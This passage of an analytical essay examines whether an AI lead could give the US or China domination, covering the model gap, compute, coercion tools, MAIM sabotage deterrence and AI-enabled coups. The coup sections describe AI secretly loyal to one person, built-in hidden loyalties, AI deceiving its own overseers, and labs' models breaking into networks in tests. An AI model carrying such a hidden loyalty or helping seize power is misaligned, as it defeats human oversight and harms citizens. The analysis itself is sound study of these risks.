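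The model also leaves out explicit trade and the possibility that copying gets easier as the gap grows, either of which could help a follower. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, the gap would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size. The main version also treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human workers, which today's systems are not. In November, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tried six leading models on its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the group's standard for an employee, according to its list of studies, *Our latest work*.

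### How far China trails

Current evidence can't settle what would happen after AGI, but it shows how quickly AI spreads now. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a useful measure because the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the models that American companies sell. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the leading American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. The companies may have reached these levels earlier in private, so the true gap could be larger.

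Other measures also put the gap at months. The model-sharing site Hugging Face estimates two to five months and says costs are about a tenth as high in some uses, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The higher figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

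Chinese labs have stayed this close with far less hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power this year as its American rival Nvidia. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. American export controls have therefore failed to keep many chips out of China, but they still leave it at a large disadvantage.

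Free models also give China a version of the development flywheel. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March and more than 170,000 by December. These numbers show that the models are popular, but they don't measure how much Alibaba learns as a result. They do show that a country can start this loop from second place, whereas in RAND's simulations the loop helps the leader.

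The reinvestment loop favours the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they have much less to spend on chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If the gap does widen, it will be evidence that a government can slow the spread of AI without nationalisation.

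Computing power is growing very fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the amount companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output, and Epoch AI argues that any acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Sytsma's simulations allow for spending of up to 10%, about what a country might mobilise in a major war, so most of them assume much higher spending than today's.

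### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

Sytsma's results depend mostly on whether AI progress reinforces itself, and Google DeepMind gave different impressions of this within two months. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He did not go as far as saying that the process runs by itself, according to Faisal's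 *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. If each new advance takes more work than the last, AI could do much of that work while progress continues at its old pace. The lab may also have changed its view after releasing three more models in the five weeks following its October report. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to sound impressive, and neither statement shows how far the lab would have got without AI. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They must find the agents useful, but the figure doesn't measure how much they discover.

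Even a clear speed-up in research would widen a lead only if the leader gained more from it than its rivals did. Sytsma's upper limit is for a case in which only the leader has automated its research. At present, Chinese labs can use open models that are only months behind the best American ones to help with their research. If both countries' labs sped up together, the gap between them might stay at three or four months.

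A lead of the same number of months would matter more if AI progress sped up. If progress became four times as fast, a lab three months behind would lack advances that now take a year to achieve. A rival that copied the leader well could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

### What late adoption could cost poorer countries

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies, and countries far from the frontier fall furthest behind. Income per person in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today. Mali adopted the inventions of the Industrial Revolution late and used them less. At 2% annual growth, a country ten years behind the leader has an income about 18% lower, but at 18% growth its income is about 80% lower.

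Poorer countries would probably use AGI later even if nobody withheld it. More of their people work in farming and mining, which are harder to automate than office jobs. These countries also pay higher interest on loans for machines, and many lack reliable electricity. Low wages remove much of the incentive to automate. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi's capital who earns $2,000. If the cost of using machines halves every three years, a country where machines cost ten times as much relative to wages would find the same job worth automating about ten years later.

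A rough calculation assumes that rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18% a year, and that low- and middle-income countries other than China follow ten years later. After 25 years, the 5.4 billion people in those countries would have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. Each year of faster adoption would be worth about $42.6 trillion to them in today's money, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

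These figures depend on robots that can do most physical work, and on growth far above what most economists expect. If people remained better than machines at farming or sewing, poorer countries could specialise in that work and sell the products to rich ones. They might also earn more from minerals used in chips and batteries. Even in the pessimistic case they would grow, but much later than the leaders.

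Free model weights would help a country like Malawi less than they help China, because a Malawian company that downloads Kimi still needs electricity, machines and loans. A superpower that restricted exports to stay ahead of its main rival could easily lengthen the delay for countries that were never competing with it. If the calculation is right, two more years of delay would cost those 5.4 billion people about $85 trillion.

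## Whether an AI lead can be turned into coercion, and how rivals could stop it

To coerce other countries, a government needs something it can withhold or destroy, and victims who can't do much in return. A country can therefore be many times richer than its neighbours and still fail to make them obey. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) distinguishes two degrees of such power. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly get its way, but it might lose some of its own cities, so it could have this advantage and never dare to use it. If it had what Delaney calls an overwhelming advantage, it would suffer almost no losses.

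### Withholding AI, cloud services and chips

The easiest threat to make is to cut off a service. This works if the customer depends on the service, has no good substitute and knows what it must do to get the service back. The June export order showed how fast Washington can cut off foreign users of a model, but Washington demanded nothing from their governments. Access was more clearly conditional in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine after a public quarrel between the two presidents. It resumed about a week later, once Ukraine had accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. No country yet depends on a foreign AI model as much as Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, depended on American intelligence. A country might if AI ran its hospitals, tax offices and army, and if the alternatives were much worse.

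Cloud services give a government similar leverage over anyone who keeps files and software on a foreign company's computers. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. This alarmed Indian companies but didn't change India's policy on Russian oil.

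Controls on advanced chips are the most developed of these tools. They require a near-monopoly, the cooperation of the allies who make the chips and the machinery to produce them, and enough inspectors to catch smugglers. American controls have left China short of computing power, but China hasn't changed its policy on Taiwan or its political system to get them lifted. Tighter controls could perhaps make a rival submit, but this is conjecture.

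### Cyber operations and automated forces

To coerce a country by hacking, an attacker would have to disrupt its essential services for long enough to force a concession, and do so again if it refused. AI is making the hacking easier. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) treats Claude Mythos's skill at finding software vulnerabilities as a glimpse of the growing stakes between the United States and China. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, and disruption has rarely made countries comply. Ukraine made no concessions after a Russian cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 of its people for several hours in 2015.

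Automated forces would let a leader fight without risking many soldiers or relying on their consent. They would require huge numbers of reliable machines and the factories to build replacements. China may have the advantage here, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A country with slightly better AI but far fewer factories could lose a long war fought with machines.

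The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February shows how advanced military AI has become. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The number of targets struck measures the campaign's speed, not its accuracy or political success.

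The same war nearly led to a confrontation with China. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, circulated in the American military that spring, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence on the cargo. Officials found the error shortly before American forces were due to board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

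Biddle thinks the incident could have ended in human extinction, which is possible but far from likely. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship and found none, and the accusation led only to a diplomatic row. AI adds more reports of this kind, written faster and in a confident tone, during crises when officers have little time to check them.

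### Disarming a nuclear power

Any attempt to conquer China or Russia, or to overthrow either government, would face the threat of nuclear retaliation. To remove that threat, the country with the AI lead would have to disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could order a launch. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025. Disabling 95% of them would leave 30, and disabling 99% would leave six.

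Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear rival, because states can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks and physical sabotage would probably miss dozens of warheads. The leading state also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to risk its cities on a plan that had worked only in simulations. AI-assisted sensors and missile defences exist, but no government has shown that it can disarm a major nuclear power, so this route remains conjecture. Foreign officials may fear it anyway, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the threat could worry them more as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible.

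Nuclear deterrence protects a country from invasion, but not from milder coercion such as a cancelled cloud contract, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that. And most of the countries that worry about American or Chinese AI have no nuclear weapons.

### Supply chains and allies

Some countries can retaliate by withholding goods themselves. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. After Trump met Xi that month, Beijing suspended the controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands more companies. The Netherlands and Taiwan have comparable leverage through their roles in chipmaking. Using this leverage weakens it, because each use gives the target a reason to develop another supplier.

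Allies can also restrain a leading state by refusing it bases, machinery or data centre sites. But the countries with the most to withhold from Washington, such as Japan and South Korea, also rely on it for their defence, so they would hesitate to use that power. A country with no such partners and nothing the leading state needs would have to hope that another great power chose to protect it.

This leverage could cause a war over Taiwan, since both superpowers want its chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

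### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals could also attack the AI project itself before it gave the leader decisive power. This idea is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls on states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, stay competitive, and deter one another from racing for a monopoly. It argues that a state about to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not start one. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

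The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still destroy the other after being hit first. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM's sabotage would come before the dangerous capability existed, much as the United States acted against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they published that comparison, the United States was at war with Iran. The precedent is not reassuring, although the dispute went well beyond the nuclear programme.

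In their version, states would start with spying and cyberattacks and threaten physical strikes on data centres only if those failed. They would also talk regularly about what each would tolerate, and eventually allow inspections. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without people.

Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and gives his own odds for each.

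| Step, assuming the ones before it | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is the more dangerous outcome. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

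#### Whether rivals could see the danger coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell when to act against a rival's AI project. Satellites can count data centres but cannot detect a new algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a real breakthrough and never get another chance to act. Better spying would help, but the same spies could steal the research, and each side would have more reason to hide its work.

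Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most forecasts, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that states would misread each other in any AI race, with or without MAIM. Both replies are partly persuasive, but in late 2026 Google DeepMind's own statements left outsiders unsure how much AI was speeding up its research, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder to judge when a rival had crossed the threshold.

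#### Whether anyone would believe the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND analysts, is the best-known criticism of MAIM. It argues that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, a point Mazarr repeats in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A smaller attack would be easier to carry out but could still bring severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the American government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also think a sabotaged project could recover by rebuilding or moving its training elsewhere.

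The RAND analysts add that sabotage may be too mild a punishment to deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if rivals sabotaged the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful without stopping a project completely. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to protection, and it may choose safer methods. They also argue that red lines needn't be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

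Cyber sabotage is a more credible threat than missile strikes. States already hack each other, so the threat is believable, but sabotage may only delay a determined rival. Bombing data centres would do more damage, so a government would be less likely to risk it. American strategists are trying to discourage both kinds of attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

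#### Whether it would start the war it is meant to prevent

Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's labs in near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from superintelligence itself, and that a state without agreed warnings would be more likely to panic. They may be right that the incentive to sabotage exists even without a public doctrine, but such a doctrine could also make sabotage seem normal to officials who would otherwise have ruled it out.

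The security measures that Aschenbrenner wants would make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that mutual sabotage threats require security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the weights but that still lets a rival state see and sabotage the project. They rate the risk of war as high both for an American national project and for a world of mutual sabotage threats, medium for light regulation of private labs, and low for an international halt, which they favour.

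Mazarr would protect the labs instead. He points out that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He wants both superpowers to promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and defend their systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race.

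Mazarr bases his plan on the belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so no state will get a sudden chance at world domination. If he is wrong and one lab leaps ahead, even strong defences will give its rivals little protection.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The closest historical test of whether a technological lead can be turned into coercion is the four years when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The bomb helped end the war with Japan in August 1945. It may also have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the planes that supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948–49, and given Western Europeans some confidence that the United States could defend them. Historians can't be sure of either effect, because nobody knows what Stalin would have done otherwise.

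Failures of atomic coercion are easier to document than successes. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, but at a conference in London in September 1945 his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and won the Chinese civil war in 1949.

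This was partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 the Harmon report, a secret American study, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself defeat the country or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman did not try this.

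The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Stalin had poured resources into the project after Hiroshima, and spies gave his scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb. The CIA had thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, so it misjudged the pace of a project that needed reactors, mines and thousands of workers.

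The history of the American atomic monopoly gives reason to doubt that a technical lead brings obedience, and today's follower is in some ways better placed than Stalin was. China trails by months, can download good models and already has nuclear weapons. But superintelligence might be able to design a better bomb, run a factory and search for the other side's missiles, none of which an atomic bomb could do. The leading country can also use AI to apply limited pressure, by cutting off one ministry or one bank, while Truman had no limited way to use a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union had little means of disrupting the American programme in 1946, whereas China could at least try to disrupt an American AI project instead of waiting out the monopoly while it caught up.

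### Why likely domination invites an early attack

A rival's incentive to attack first, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges, grows as domination looks more likely. Suppose the rival rates the harm it would suffer from domination at 100 and the harm from carrying out sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 20. If sabotage were sure to work, it would be worthwhile once the chance of domination passed 20%. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40%. A rival that expected the project to move soon into protected sites would have to decide earlier, while it could still do damage.

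*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear weapons usually have the opposite effect. The smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success needs a prize of about 12, while one with a 10% chance needs a prize of 910. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make patience sensible. The paper argues that this protection disappears in a race to AGI, because the loser could no longer retaliate. That follows only if AGI really does cancel nuclear deterrence, which is the least certain step in the argument for domination.

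Whether governments believe AGI gives a first-mover advantage may matter more than whether it does. In RAND exercises described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, participants who believed this wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required the American government to bypass its normal procedures. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article written by the same people as *Superintelligence Strategy*, asked Americans to imagine Beijing on the verge of superintelligence. While presenting the report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Washington think tank CNAS, called on the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures against China's AI, according to Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). Chinese planners could make the same case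 for measures against American labs.

Nationalisation would probably make the dilemma worse. A rival can see a commercial lab as a business that wants customers, including foreign ones. A secret central project with military guards looks much more like a bid for power, even if its managers intend only to keep the technology safe. A government that wants such a project has to weigh every gain in secrecy against the alarm it causes abroad.

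*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both superpowers. But in June, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reported little sign of an arms control agreement. Each side would have to believe promises that the other could break once it had won. Delaney suggests writing one such promise into the model constitution, so that American AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to train a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight restriction. China would also need a way to check that the model it had inspected was the one the American military was using.

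## How authoritarian rule could result, and whether it would last

A government's promise not to misuse AGI means little if nobody can hold its leader to it, and the people best placed to do so are often those who carry out the leader's orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The troops hung back, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If the troops had been robots built to obey the president, they might have emptied the building before anyone could vote.

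### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the country and workers to pay for both, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could take away this power to refuse. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.

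The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. It would have to outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and some of it would have to control robots that could do a soldier's job. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run one to ten billion copies of such an AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Physical work would be harder to automate. By a rough estimate, a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1, but nobody has built a robot that can match people at every task.

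Workers also have power because governments need their taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a government that could raise most of its money from a few AI projects might also become less accountable. A general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

A plotter could seize power without replacing the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coups succeed when the rest of the army believes they have already succeeded. Officers who dislike the plotters still go along with them if they expect everyone else to, which is why plotters seize radio stations. Davidson therefore thinks a plotter might need to control only 10% of military AI, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.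 An army might choose AI that stands aside in a crisis because this seems cautious, but that choice could make a coup easier.

### How a head of state could use a central project

Generals stage military coups, while elected leaders carry out executive coups by gradually removing the checks on their own power. This happened in Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A head of state who controlled a central AI project would find an executive coup easier, since many of the steps could look legal.

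#### Openly loyal AI

The American president commands the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey him would sound reasonable, and Davidson thinks current law might allow it. Forethought describes how this could go wrong without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, the army rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. Nobody notices the mistake until the president gives an illegal order.

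The same could happen in the civil service, where officials now leak, resign or stall when they think an instruction is wrong. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent investigated for every minor offence. The damage would be greatest in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

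#### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. A president has less need of this because he can demand loyalty openly, but the director of a central project might find it useful. Forethought imagines a director who replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it build a hidden loyalty into every later system. The armed forces buy drones and robots designed by these systems. When the president moves towards a war that the director opposes, the robots surround the White House. This scenario is not a forecast, but it gives presidents a selfish reason to want safeguards, because a leader who sets up a central project to gain power may end up handing that power to its director.

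Davidson told AXRP that the plotter's main difficulty would be secrecy. The plotter would have to destroy training records and lock away old versions of the model, because a test invented five years later could still expose the plot. Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems, which contractors and security officers inspect. A plotter who trained an AI to deceive everyone else would also have to worry that it was deceiving him. Davidson thinks this worry would deter fewer people than one might hope, because the plotter could hold some tests back from the AI's training and use them to check it.

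#### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A leader who kept the best AI for himself could attempt a coup without robot soldiers. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses a vast AI workforce to win elections by landslides and find grounds for prosecuting his opponents. He also has it carry out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. His opponents could fight back if they had AI of similar quality, so the danger depends on how far his AI is ahead of theirs.

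Labs already hold back some of their strongest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to just over 40 organisations in April because it was so good at hacking, and an Anthropic employee expected other companies to match the model within six to 18 months. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, which The Information called part of a "new normal" after the administration's clash with Anthropic.

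In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model, Model 2, that appeared stronger than the best version of Mythos. On a test of how well AI can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). By late November, Axios was reporting that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released.

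The labs have good safety reasons for holding such models back, and a model that many employees can use is very different from one person's private adviser. But if a central project were equally cautious, only a few officials would have access to the strongest models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls the ability to decide who gets frontier models "a new form of power", which companies and the White House have both used this year.

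### Where the state is already authoritarian

Davidson thinks China and Russia face a very high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, because their leaders are already at least halfway to one. He told AXRP that he sometimes feels "a bit hopeless" about preventing it. In China, "coup" might be the wrong word, since AI would mostly entrench the existing system.

But even Xi Jinping depends on other people. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, officially for corruption. If the army obeyed its leader automatically, he would have less reason to worry about his generals, and they would lose their last means of restraining him. Senior party members therefore have their own reasons to prevent one man from controlling military AI. For such countries, Davidson mainly suggests warning people who still have some power there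 about the danger.

A rule that AI must obey the law would protect Americans better than it would protect Chinese citizens. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two, so an AI that followed Chinese law would have had no legal grounds to oppose Xi's third term. The United States has more restraints on its leaders to lose than China does, but AI could make it much harder for China to build new ones.

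The loss would matter abroad too. Davidson thinks that while power inside the United States stays divided, the country is unlikely to dominate others as fully as it could. A dictator could ignore objections and order every company to charge foreigners the highest possible price. An American ally that was safe enough in 2026 would have no such assurance after a coup in Washington.

### What the evidence shows so far

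The best evidence that AI has helped an authoritarian government predates chatbots. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with records of local protests, mostly from the 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. The economists tested whether it worked by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to fewer additional protests in places where the police had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for private customers. The economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest.

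Cities that bought the cameras may also have tightened control in other ways, which is difficult to rule out. Police officers also still have to arrest the protesters that the cameras identify. The study is therefore good evidence that AI makes human enforcers more effective, but it doesn't show whether a government could do without them.

Data on democratic decline are relevant to whether American institutions could restrain a president who controlled AGI. The V-Dem Institute asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to judge political systems, and combines their answers into an index from 0 to 1. The United States scored 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, it fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. That year, the measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century. The scores for elections held steady,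 but V-Dem updates them only in election years, so they describe the 2024 election.

These are expert judgements that supporters of the administration would dispute. They also describe a decline that people caused without AI doing their jobs. They matter because most plans for a safe central project rely on Congress to supervise it.

V-Dem also found that ten countries, including Brazil and Poland, were becoming more democratic again in 2025 after a period of decline. In most of them the turning point was an election. In Botswana a party that had governed for almost six decades lost in 2024 and handed over power. A change like that needs officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who won't keep the loser in office. If AI did both jobs, whether the loser left office would depend on what the AI's makers had trained it to do.

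### Why twentieth-century dictatorships ended

A dictatorship that collapsed after ten years would still be a disaster for the people under it, but other countries could hope to outlast it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of life, come to an end. He warned that history offers few cases, with the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counting as roughly one.

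Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that their rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. The next generation of leaders changed the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping turned China into a milder dictatorship with freer markets. Mikhail Gorbachev later lost control of his reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

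Caplan thinks the successors softened mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials were the most likely to see life abroad, and what they saw made them lose faith in their own system. A regime could shut itself off, as Albania did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better system to compare it with and there would be no rivals. Caplan adds that a world of several totalitarian states, like the one in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be stable, because foreign competition threatens such regimes mainly when some of the competitors are free.

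Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The more serious threat to the regime came from officials who had secretly stopped believing in it. On this view, the facial recognition that Beraja and his colleagues studied was of limited help because it targeted the public rather than officials. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could expose doubters, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

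Caplan didn't consider AI that could replace officials altogether. Such AI would deal with the weakness he identified, because it would not be demoralised by seeing life abroad. AI could also do research at home, so a closed country might no longer fall so far behind.

His theory applies less to present-day China. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted well without this technology, because many of them make their citizens reasonably prosperous and can let them travel without much risk to the regime. The example of other countries already does little to restrain such governments.

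### Whether AI could preserve a regime's goals

Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. The most detailed argument that AI could cause it is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper begins by observing that human institutions drift because their members die, forget, disagree and reinterpret the founders' wishes. An AI that had learned those wishes in detail could be stored as a digital file, and an exact copy would follow them as closely in a thousand years as on the first day.

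Files also get damaged, but errors are easy to correct when there are several copies. Suppose a government keeps five copies of a record in different places, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If it compares them every year and restores any that disagree with the majority, it loses the record only when at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and it becomes negligible with more copies. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so keeping several doesn't protect against a hacker who can reach all of them.

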